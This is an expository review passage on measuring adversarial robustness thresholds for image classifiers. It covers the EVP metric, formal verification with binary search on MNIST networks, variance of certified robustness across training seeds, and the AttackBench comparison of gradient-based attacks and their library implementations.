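The formula adjusts sensibly for the number of classes, but it doesn't address the question that motivates EVP. It sets the threshold at an accuracy noticeably better than guessing, which is much less than a user needs. It is hard to think of a use for a 1,000-class classifier that is wrong 98.3% of the time. In their main illustrations, McCoppin and colleagues set τ at 50% for ImageNet and 70% for CIFAR-10 instead of using the default.

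They say that τ should come from the costs and benefits of a particular application, and they leave methods for finding it to future work. That is the right source, but a published benchmark has no particular application, so in practice the researcher picks τ. A researcher could favour model A by reporting EVP at 50%, or model B by reporting it at the default of 25%. Fixing τ before the test would prevent this, as would plotting EVP against τ, which McCoppin and colleagues do.

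The sharp cutoff is another weakness. EVP counts an accuracy just above τ in full and ignores one just below it, so A's EVP rises from 2.7 to 5.5 when τ drops from 80% to 70%. McCoppin and colleagues mention "soft" thresholds as a possible extension. EVP also assumes that all perturbation sizes are equally likely, in place of knowledge about real attackers. It takes more computation than a single score because a fixed-budget attack has to run again at each perturbation size. The researchers recommend steps of at most 0.1 in ℓ2.

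### What a stated threshold must specify

"The critical threshold is 6/255" could describe one image or ten thousand, and a guarantee or a failed search. To be usable, such a statement needs four pieces of information:

- **The norm.** A size of 6/255 in ℓ∞ and the same number in ℓ2 allow very different changes.
- **An image or a population.** For a population, the statement must name the test set and say whether images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack count as 0 or drop out.
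- **The level.** A population threshold needs its τ, and a median or a mean needs to be called by its name.
- **An attack or a proof.** An attack supports "at most" and should be named, while a proof supports "at least".

Model B's result at τ = 80% would then read: "In ℓ∞, over all ten test images, robust accuracy falls below 80% once ε exceeds 6/255." This sentence needs no qualification because the example assumes exact critical values. If those values came from PGD, 6/255 would be an upper bound on the threshold, and if they came from an incomplete verifier, it would be a lower bound.

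## Thresholds measured by formal verification

An attack gives only an upper bound on an image's critical ε, but a complete verifier can bound it from both sides. Given enough time, the verifier either proves that no allowed change to the image causes the network to make an error at a given ε, or finds a change that does. Repeating this at several values of ε narrows the critical ε to a range between the largest value proven safe and the smallest value at which the verifier found an error. These are the most exact thresholds researchers have, but so far they can obtain them only for small networks.

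### What a complete verifier proves

The verifier works with the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. An image is robust at ε if the margin stays above 0 everywhere within the budget, so the verifier has to establish how low the margin can go.

The lowest margin is easy to compute within one of the linear regions that Bastani and colleagues' attack searches, but a perturbation that can switch $n$ rectified linear units on or off may reach up to $2^n$ such regions. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. They compute a quick, pessimistic lower bound on the margin over the whole budget. If the bound is above 0, the proof is finished. If not, they split the problem in two, for example by treating a unit's "on" and "off" states separately, and compute a tighter bound for each half.

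A toy case shows why splitting helps. Suppose a perturbation can move one quantity $z$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin is

$$1.5-\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z).$$

Each of the two units can reach 1, so a bound that treats them separately puts the lowest margin at −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. Splitting the problem at $z=0$ gives a tighter bound. When $z$ is positive, the second unit is always 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. When $z$ is negative, the first unit is always 0, and the same bound holds. The margin is positive in both cases, so the image is robust.

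Researchers set a time limit on the splitting, so a query can end in a proof, an adversarial example or no answer. A proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, but computers round numbers when they run it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors in which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

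### Bracketing the critical value

A proof of robustness at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and an adversarial example at one ε is also valid at every larger one. A binary search can therefore find the threshold by testing the middle of the range, discarding the half that the result settles, and repeating. Bosman and colleagues (2025) searched a grid of 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the verifier proves an image safe at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, the critical ε is between the two, and they record the lower value, 0.003.

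Time-outs widen this bracket. Suppose the image is safe at 0.003, the queries at 0.005 and 0.007 time out, and the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.009. The recorded value is still 0.003, but the bracket is now 0.006 wide instead of 0.002. Bosman and colleagues call this width the verification gap, and they call a time-out or memory failure inside the final bracket a "critical termination". A time-out elsewhere does not affect the result, since a later proof at a larger ε replaces the missing answer. Because they always record the lower end, missing answers can only make a network look less robust than it is.

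Ordinary binary search runs one query at a time, so one slow query delays the whole search. Bosman and colleagues therefore adapted k-binary search, which runs $k$ queries in parallel and divides the remaining range into $k+1$ equal parts. With $k=2$, the first queries on their grid are at about 0.133 and 0.267. An adversarial example at 0.133 makes the query at 0.267 unnecessary, so the program cancels it and searches below 0.133. Likewise, a proof of robustness at 0.267 makes the query at 0.133 unnecessary. If one query finishes without settling the other, the program starts a new query in the middle of the remaining range.

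They compared five values of $k$ on the same images, with one processor core per query.

| Parallel queries (k) | Average queries per image | Processor hours per image | Elapsed hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

All five settings led to the same critical values. Running more queries in parallel saved time up to $k=8$, but it also caused redundant work and left less memory for each query. The theoretical limit for $k=1$ is 8 queries, but one search needed 74. The limit assumes at most one missing answer per search, and the average was 1.68. Bosman and colleagues chose $k=2$, which needed the fewest queries, for their main experiments.

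### Twelve MNIST networks

The main experiments used 12 existing MNIST classifiers that other verification studies had also used. All were fully connected networks with conventional training, and their test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those that each network misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. They allowed one hour per query. Only 61 of the searches ended with a failed query inside the bracket, so nearly all the critical values are exact to within one grid step. The whole set took 8,132 processor hours.

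On training images, the mean critical ε ranged from 0.030 for the least robust network to 0.073 for the most robust, or roughly 8 to 19 steps on the 0–255 scale. The robustness curves crossed, as they did in the previous section's attack-based comparisons, but here weak attacks cannot be the reason. At ε = 0.012, the network "net" was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for "net" and 66% for "relu_4_1024".

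The critical ε of an image also depends heavily on the network. For each pair of networks, Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by fragility and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. On training images, it was highest, at 0.82, between two six-layer networks that differ only in width. It was lowest between "net" and "relu_4_1024", at 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images, so the digits that are fragile for one of them barely predict those that are fragile for the other. Even when two networks failed on the same image, they often mistook it for different digits. A set of "hard" images chosen with one network may therefore be easy for another.

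### What a test on 100 images can show

Bosman and colleagues found support for a log-normal distribution of critical values in 11 of the 12 networks. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal curve, which gives many small values and a long tail of large ones. If critical values reliably followed this distribution, researchers could estimate the whole robustness curve from a few images.

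The evidence for the log-normal fit is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two curves: the share of images with a critical ε below each value, and the share that a log-normal distribution predicts. The test rejects the log-normal if the largest vertical distance between the curves exceeds a limit. At the usual 5% level, this limit is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ images, or 13.6 percentage points for 100 images and 6.8 for 400. A network can pass with 100 images even if its true curve is several points away from log-normal. The limit also applies only if researchers chose the log-normal curve in advance. If they fit it to the same images, it will lie closer to the data, making the test even less likely to reject the log-normal.

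With 100 images, even a log-normal distribution is hard to distinguish from a normal one using this test. Three of the networks had a mean critical ε of about 0.072 and a standard deviation of about 0.036. Normal and log-normal curves with those two values differ by at most about 9 points. That difference is within the test's limit for 100 images but exceeds the limit for 400.

Bosman and colleagues tried a larger sample, computing critical values for another 400 training images on five networks, and the log-normal hypothesis no longer passed. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values rounded to a grid. The grid may well explain part of it, since rounding gives the measured curve small jumps that a smooth distribution lacks. But one would also expect this result if the log-normal is only an approximation, and the data cannot separate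 the two explanations.

J. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported normal distributions in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (preprint 2020, published 2023). They wanted to use critical values to detect adversarial inputs, and approximated the critical ε of the first 100 valid inputs for each of 34 networks. A normal distribution passed the D'Agostino–Pearson test for 25 networks and failed it for 9. This test is sensitive to asymmetry and heavy tails, so it should be better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov at detecting a log-normal's long tail. The 25 passes may therefore reflect a real difference, either in the networks or in the approximate critical values. The normal distribution failed in the case most like Bosman and colleagues' study, a fully connected MNIST network with exact critical values, so the two papers agree on this network although they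 disagree about networks in general.

Small samples can hide other differences too. With 100 images from each set, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and suggested that critical values from training images could describe a network's overall robustness. A follow-up by some of the same researchers used 1,000 images from each set and did find a significant difference for "net".

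*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, estimates the ε at which a chosen small share of correctly classified images, such as 5%, has failed. For 5%, this is the population threshold for τ = 95%, with misclassified images left out. One of the paper's two methods assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of critical values. It sorts the values and takes an interval between two of them, which for 100 images are the second and eleventh smallest. The other method assumes a log-normal distribution. In trials on three MNIST networks, the log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the assumption-free method needed at least 200. Using fewer images helps when each takes hours to verify, but the trials covered only conventionally trained networks, where the log-normal is at least a fair approximation.

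### Adversarial training and larger networks

Bosman and colleagues then retrained the weakest and strongest of the 12 architectures on adversarial examples. PGD training raised the mean critical ε on training images from 0.030 to 0.270 for the weakest and from 0.073 to 0.290 for the strongest. The gain for the strongest is slightly overstated, because the mean leaves out misclassified images and clean test accuracy fell from 94.1% to 78.2%.

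The researchers conclude that most critical ε distributions of adversarially trained networks are not log-normal. The clearest evidence comes from the fully connected MNIST networks, where the brackets are still narrow. The researchers trained each architecture with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method, and tested the log-normal fit on training and test images. It failed in seven of the eight cases. Several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks passed, but each had only 13 to 25 solved images, and with so few, the measured curve can be more than 25 points from log-normal without failing the test.

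Adversarial training also made verification slower. For the weakest architecture, PGD training raised the number of time-outs from 3 to 178. The problem was severe on harder datasets. Bosman and colleagues tested networks for CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. According to Le and Cao, it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The grid step was 1/255, or about 0.004, and each query again had a one-hour limit. The table gives results on test images for three architectures. An image is "unsolved" if the verifier answered none of its queries.

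| Network | Training | Searches with a critical termination | Unsolved images | Average verification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | Conventional | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | Conventional | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |
| GTSRB, cnn_deep_game | Conventional | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
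| GTSRB, cnn_deep_game | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the average lower bound was 0.010 and the average gap was 0.046, so a typical bracket runs from about 3/255 to 14/255. The budget most papers use, 8/255, is in the middle of this range, so an hour of verification per query did not establish whether a typical image was robust at that budget. For nearly half the images, verification gave no information. Bosman and colleagues therefore dropped the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. The network has about 62,000 units and 2.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

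The time-outs cluster around the critical ε. Far below it, even a crude lower bound on the margin is above 0, and far above it, adversarial examples are plentiful and easy to find. Close to it, the lowest margin is almost 0, so the verifier needs very tight bounds to prove robustness or a very precise search to find an adversarial example. The queries that determine the threshold therefore take more computing time than the others.

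Comparing networks by their lower bounds can therefore be misleading. For a small convolutional MNIST network, the average lower bound was 0.159 with PGD training and 0.149 with DiffAI, a training method that builds approximate proofs into the loss function. These averages are close, but the PGD network's true critical values could be considerably higher, because its average gap between lower and upper bounds was 0.037, compared with 0.006 for the DiffAI network. The DiffAI network was also much easier to verify, taking about 160 hours of computation compared with nearly 2,000 for the PGD network. A ranking by lower bounds therefore partly reflects how easy each network is to verify, as well as how robust it is.

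Later work aims to make verification faster. Most verifiers check images one at a time, although many images in a test set are similar. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes complete verification of groups of images at a single ε to reduce total time. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses ℓ0 perturbations, where ε is the number of pixels an attacker may change. With a 30-minute limit for most networks, it verified 99.8% of candidate cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. Its CIFAR-10 test stopped at three pixels because the bounds were already loose there.

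### Differences between classes

A threshold for a whole test set can hide classes that are much more fragile than the rest. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues computed critical values for three of the 12 MNIST networks, using 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. For "relu_4_1024", the distributions of critical values on test images differed significantly for 36 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. The ranking of the networks by robustness also changed from digit to digit.

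They also asked how large a change must be to turn an image into a particular wrong class, because some errors are worse than others. In their example, mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit for a stop sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h limit. A verifier can test this by checking the margin against only the chosen class. For images of the digit 9, the critical values differed significantly between most target digits. The researchers announced experiments on traffic signs but reported results only for MNIST. Precise per-class thresholds for traffic signs will be hard to obtain, given the wide brackets on GTSRB in the larger study.

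### Differences between training runs

All the results so far describe individual trained networks, but training also depends on a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in this seed. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, so accuracy varied little between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query, and measured the share of images that it proved safe, which they call certified robustness.

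| ε (ℓ∞) | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The best and worst seeds were as much as 83 points apart, so if a researcher had trained only one network and tested it at 0.007, the result would have depended heavily on the seed.

The spread looks much less dramatic as a difference in thresholds. Between 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified robustness falls by 59.3 points, or about 29.7 points for every 0.001 of ε. Suppose that every seed produces the same curve, only shifted left or right. The shift that corresponds to one standard deviation is then

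$$\frac{28.9}{(81.6-22.3)/0.002}\approx 0.001.$$

The threshold appears to vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.001, which is around 14% of the ε at which mean certified robustness falls to 50% (about 0.0071). The curve is so steep that a shift of this size changes the score at a fixed ε by almost 30 points. The true shift is probably slightly smaller, because averaging shifted curves makes the mean curve flatter than the individual ones.

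Le and Cao repeated the experiment on a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory dataset for detecting frost in images of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy. They tested six values of ε from 0.0003 to 0.0009. Mean certified robustness fell from 77.3% to 39.1%, and the threshold for a level of 50% is about 0.00078. The standard deviation across seeds was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the values and 11.8 at the largest. Around ε = 0.0006, certified robustness falls by 5.9 points per 0.0001, and the standard deviation is also 5.9 points, which implies a shift of about 0.0001, or 13% of the threshold. This is nearly the same proportion as on MNIST, even though the seeds seem to affect certified robustness far less here, because the curve is also flatter relative to its threshold.

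The share of images that a verifier proves safe within five minutes depends on both robustness and ease of verification, as the DiffAI comparison showed. Le and Cao count proofs without separating time-outs from adversarial examples, so networks trained from some seeds may have been harder to verify rather than less robust. Their MNIST threshold of 0.007 is well below the mean critical values of 0.030 to 0.073 that Bosman and colleagues found with an hour per query, although the architectures also differ.

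Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026 to find out whether published improvements could be due to lucky seeds. None of the papers gave a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the largest standard deviations on MNIST and Mars Frost. In a chi-square test, the MNIST standard deviation was significantly larger than every one of the 11 improvements. The Mars Frost standard deviation of 11.8 was significantly larger than the second-largest improvement (8.5) but not the largest (9.85).

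The missing intervals are a weakness, but the comparison overstates how many of the improvements are in doubt because it uses the largest standard deviation for each dataset. At the other five sizes on Mars Frost, the standard deviation was at most 6.3 points, and five of the 11 improvements exceed that. Le and Cao also trained their networks with an ordinary loss function, while the surveyed papers were about methods for improving certified robustness. Such methods might produce flatter curves, on which the same shift in threshold would change the score less. Repeating the published methods with several seeds would show how many of the improvements are in doubt.

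They argue that choosing the best seed after testing does not solve the problem, because it amounts to tuning on the test set. They also checked whether seeds that did well on some images did well on others, by comparing each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 96.6%, so the differences between seeds were real and a separate set of images could have identified the best network. On Mars Frost, it fell as low as 31.1%. Scores from 50 images are noisy when the networks are only about six points apart, so the low correlation may be due more to the size of the test set than to the networks.

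If a shift of about 14% is typical, the seed can't explain the difference between Bosman and colleagues' weakest and strongest MNIST networks, which have mean critical values of 0.030 and 0.073. However, four of the 12 networks have means between 0.071 and 0.073 on training images, and retraining could easily reorder them.

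## Gradient-based attacks compared under equal computation

A complete verifier can determine the threshold of a small network, but researchers depend on attacks for larger ones. The distance an attack finds depends on both how well it searches and how much computation it uses, so a fair comparison must give every attack the same computation budget. Equal numbers of iterations do not ensure equal computation, because an iteration can take two passes through the network in one attack and several times as many in another.

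### Passes hidden inside an iteration

One hundred steps of PGD use 200 passes, or 1,000 with five random starting points. Inner searches also add passes. Like L-BFGS, Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and a loss. It repeats the minimisation to find a good weighting, so trying five weights takes five times as many passes.

Some programs also run more backward passes than they need. To push an image over the boundary between its correct class and a rival, an attack may need the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. A program can subtract the scores and run one backward pass, or it can run a backward pass for each score and subtract the gradients. The answer is the same, but separate gradients double the number of backward passes. Cinà and colleagues found this in published code for CW and for FAB, a minimum-norm attack. The total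 for one image is

$$\text{passes}=\text{runs}\times\text{steps}\times(\text{forward}+\text{backward passes per step}).$$

With five weights, 100 steps and separate gradients, CW would use 5 × 100 × 3 = 1,500 passes, or 7.5 times as many as PGD with the same nominal step count.

Public libraries, including AdvLib, Foolbox and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), provide attacks that researchers can use. The table gives the number of passes per image that five ℓ2 attacks from such libraries used on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, under a limit of 2,000 passes per image.

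| Attack | Library | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN (fast minimum-norm) | AdvLib | 999 | 999 | 1,998 |
| FAB | AdvLib | 360 | 1,619 | 1,979 |
| CW | ART | 476 | 1,523 | 1,999 |
| APGD | ART | 945 | 411 | 1,356 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Foolbox | 40 | 20 | 60 |

APGD is the version of PGD that Croce and Hein developed for AutoAttack, and it sets its own step size.

### Counting passes from outside

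AttackBench counts passes without changing the attack's code by placing the network inside a wrapper that gives the same outputs and records every forward and backward pass for each image. The limit of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step, which Cinà and colleagues consider enough for attacks to converge. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label for further forward passes and a gradient of zero for further backward passes, so the attack keeps running but can no longer improve its result.

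The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds. This matters for attacks like FMN, which crosses the decision boundary many times. According to *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), FMN multiplies its current ε by 1 − γ when the network misclassifies the perturbed image and by 1 + γ when it does not, where γ starts at 0.05 and shrinks over time. If ε is 10 and the network misclassifies the image, ε drops to 9.5. If the network classifies the next image correctly, ε rises to 9.975. The last perturbation may therefore be larger than an earlier one, or may not fool the network at all. Some library implementations still return the last one, so running them directly can give worse results than AttackBench records for them.

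AttackBench sets a common limit on the number of passes, but attacks differ in how many they use. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN averaged 1,996 passes and a targeted version of APGD averaged 1,004, yet their scores were almost equal, at 92.9% and 92.2%. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step at each ε and leaves the remaining passes unused. AttackBench therefore compares attacks under a shared maximum, which is a looser condition than equal computation.

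### A line search over ε

To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack at ten values of ε and record the smallest at which it succeeds. They start at ε = 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have seen both, then narrow the range by binary search.

Suppose an attack can fool the network on a certain image only when ε is at least 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, the search goes as follows:

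1. It fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8, so the smallest successful ε is between 4 and 8.
2. It succeeds at 6, fails at 5, succeeds at 5.5 and fails at 5.25.
3. It succeeds at 5.375 and at 5.3125, which uses up the ten runs.

The result is at most 5.3125/255, within about 0.01/255 of the attack's real limit. The search assumes that an attack that fails at one ε also fails at every smaller ε. An imperfect attack can violate this assumption, and the search may then miss a smaller ε at which the attack succeeds.

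All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each run gets about 200, enough for 100 steps of PGD. A researcher who cares only about ε = 8/255 could use all 2,000 passes at that value. AttackBench's ranking therefore measures how well an attack finds small perturbations, and a fixed-budget attack might rank higher if attacks were compared only at the ε a researcher plans to use. APGD ranks near the top even with its passes divided among ten runs.

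### Local and global optimality

The distances an attack finds for all the images determine its robustness curve, and a stronger attack produces a lower curve. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by comparing its curve with that of a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. $\varepsilon_0$ is the distance at which this best curve reaches 0.

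Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of attack $a$ from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, let $A_*$ be the same area for the best attack, and let $\mathrm{acc}$ be clean accuracy. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at its clean level throughout, so its area is the full rectangle $\mathrm{acc}\cdot\varepsilon_0$. Local optimality is the area that the attack removes from this rectangle, divided by the area that the best attack removes:

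$$\xi_a=\frac{\mathrm{acc}\cdot\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\mathrm{acc}\cdot\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

It is 1 for an attack that matches the best curve and 0 for one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$. (The published formula writes the first factor as robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$, but the accompanying text and figure show that it means clean accuracy.)

Take two images that the network classifies correctly, so clean accuracy is 1. Their best-known distances are 2 and 4, which puts $\varepsilon_0$ at 4. An attack finds distances of 3 and 6. Each image contributes its distance, cut off at 4, to the area:

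- The rectangle has area 1 × 4 = 4.
- The best curve has area (2 + 4)/2 = 3.
- The attack's curve has area (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

The best attack removes an area of 1 and this attack removes 0.5, so its local optimality is 0.5.

The same calculation for any number of images gives a simpler form of the score. If $d_i$ is the attack's distance for image $i$ and $d_i^*$ is the best-known one, then over the images that the network classifies correctly,

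$$\xi_a=\frac{\sum_i\max(0,\varepsilon_0-d_i)}{\sum_i(\varepsilon_0-d_i^*)}.$$

An image has more weight in the score when its best-known distance is further below $\varepsilon_0$, and the most robust image has no weight. In the example, the attack would still score 0.5 if its distance on the second image were 4 or 400. If it found distances of 2 and 6, it would score 1 despite missing the best distance on the second image.

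A single very robust image can also change the score by widening the range. If we add a third image with a best-known distance of 20, on which the attack finds 30, the attack's distances are still 50% too long on every image, but $\varepsilon_0$ is now 20 and the score is (17 + 14 + 0)/(18 + 16 + 0), or about 0.91. Cinà and colleagues intend the penalty to be milder on more robust networks because those are harder to attack. But as a result, the same score of 0.9 can correspond to much larger errors on one network than on another.

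Global optimality is the average of the local scores over $M$ networks:

$$\xi_a^{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_{a,m}.$$

Averaging keeps an attack that suits one kind of network from leading the ranking. In ℓ2, the ALMA attack scored 98.9% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 98.4% on an adversarially trained one, the best or joint-best result on each. It scored only 37.6% on a network defended by obscuring its gradients, and its average over all five CIFAR-10 networks is about 76%.

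### The leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. The implementations came from six libraries and from the attack inventors' original code. Five of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images: an undefended network, one with a certified defence, one with obscured gradients and two with different forms of adversarial training. The other four classify ImageNet photographs, and three of these had adversarial training. The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet.

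The number of experiments is uncertain. The published version gives a total of 815, but it also reports that all 102 implementations ran on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 ran on four ImageNet networks, which makes 510 + 140 = 650.

The table gives the two highest global optimality scores for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
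| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack for ℓ0. DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction, and PDPGD adjusts the balance between perturbation size and misclassification as it runs. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

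One attack has a clear lead only in ℓ0. In the other norms, the top two are within 2.3 points of each other, and the paper gives no error bars, so their order means little. The evidence is stronger for the leading attacks as a group, since APGD, PDPGD and FMN reach the top five in several norms on both datasets. Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero, DDN and FMN. That is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the tests, although it isn't in itself a sign of unfairness, and the public code lets others check the results.

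Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues suggest that shrinking the steps over time helps an attack settle on a small perturbation. This is plausible, but the attacks differ in many other ways, and AttackBench did not test these features one at a time.

### The same attack in different libraries

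Some of the largest differences are between implementations of the same attack. For APGD in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original implementation scored 90.9% and ART's scored 25.6%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's default of five random starting points, compared with one in the original. The extra restarts use more passes at each ε, so the line search ends before it reaches small values.

The restarts probably explain only part of the gap. Extra restarts should waste passes in any norm, but on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ART's APGD scored 12% in ℓ1 and 95.8% in ℓ2. The two programs may also run different algorithms. The results tables list the 90.9% attack as "APGD-ℓ1", a variant that Croce and Hein published separately for that norm, and ART's attack only as "APGD".

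On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97% in ℓ∞ and 95.9% in ℓ2, while the original scored 39.1% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two programs maximise different losses. The original uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when all the network's class scores grow by the same factor. But the two programs performed similarly on CIFAR-10. Even on the network with obscured gradients, AdvLib's version scored 95.8% and the original 93.2%. Running one program with each loss would show how much of the ImageNet gap the loss explains.

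No library was best for everything. The next table compares the same attack in two libraries, on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2.

| Attack | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | TorchAttacks 94.9% | AdvLib 29.4% |
| Basic iterative method | Foolbox 95.3% | ART 23.8% |
| FMN | AdvLib 96.4% | Foolbox 48.0% |
| APGD | original program 96.0% | ART 54.3% |

The basic iterative method is an early relative of PGD that repeats the fast gradient sign step. All eight programs fooled the network on at least 99% of images when perturbation size was unlimited, but the weaker programs used much larger perturbations than necessary. A test that only checked whether attacks failed would have missed this, and a researcher who used the weaker programs would have overestimated the network's robustness at small ε. The two PGD programs used the same number of passes, to within one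 or two.

Other faults were easier to notice because they caused crashes. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed during projection, and TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, crashed on certain labels. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that such faults may have inflated published results and that the field may need to re-evaluate its best methods. AttackBench shows that this risk is real, but it did not re-test the published claims.

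### How far to trust the scores

Optimality is relative to the best distances found so far. Suppose a new attack finds distances of 1 and 3 for the two images in the earlier example. Then $\varepsilon_0$ falls from 4 to 3, and the optimality of the attack that found 3 and 6 drops from 0.5 to 0, even though its own results haven't changed. A score near 100% therefore means only that the other tested attacks rarely did better. A complete verifier could provide a fixed reference by computing exact distances, at least for small networks.

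The quality of the reference also varies between norms. On CIFAR-10, it combines 42 implementations in ℓ2 but only six in ℓ0. The reference includes the attack's own results, so an attack with few strong rivals is scored largely against itself. This may partly explain σ-zero's 98.4% and the high scores on ImageNet, where Cinà and colleagues dropped many of the implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 and ran no more than ten per norm.

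The detailed results contain a more serious anomaly. In ℓ2, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it cannot have searched for a perturbation. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was 5.2%, presumably the share of images the network already got wrong. By the formula it should score 0, but the table lists 66.2%. Its scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks average 63%, well above the 40.6% for Foolbox's DeepFool, which succeeded on 98.6% of images. Several other programs with low success rates also have suspiciously high scores. The leading attacks succeed on almost every image, so this fault should not affect their scores directly, but the middle of the ranking is unreliable until someone explains the anomaly.

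Developers can add a new attack to the ranking without rerunning the old tests. They submit a file with the distance for each image, and AttackBench identifies the images by a digital fingerprint. The file doesn't include the adversarial images, so an incorrect distance could enter the reference and lower every other attack's score. If the images were required, the maintainers could check each reported distance with one forward pass.

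The scores above come from the April 2025 conference paper, but Cinà and colleagues promise a continuously updated leaderboard. Their follow-up later that year, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, adds no experiments. In it, they again recommend σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, and urge users to check a library's code before relying on its results, particularly where laws such as the European AI Act require robustness.

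### Tuning an attack to its target

AttackBench runs each implementation with its default settings, except for changes that fit CW's search into 2,000 passes. Many people use the libraries this way, but poor defaults can put a good algorithm at a disadvantage. ART, for example, defaults to five restarts, which any user could change.

Mura and colleagues argue that default attack settings make networks look too robust, and they automate the search for better settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) had already treated FMN's loss function, its method of updating the perturbation and its step-size schedule as interchangeable parts. *HO-FMN* adds a more efficient search. For each combination of parts, the program tries some settings on a set of tuning images and records the median distance. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median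 for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial uses settings for which the predicted median is low or the prediction is uncertain. After all the trials, the program attacks the network with the best combination.

Mura and colleagues tested 12 robust networks and report that the tuned attack found smaller perturbations than competing attacks did. An image that fools the network is a valid adversarial example however the attacker found it, so tuning does not carry the usual risk of overfitting. But the best settings can differ between networks, so the attacker has to tune the attack again for each one.

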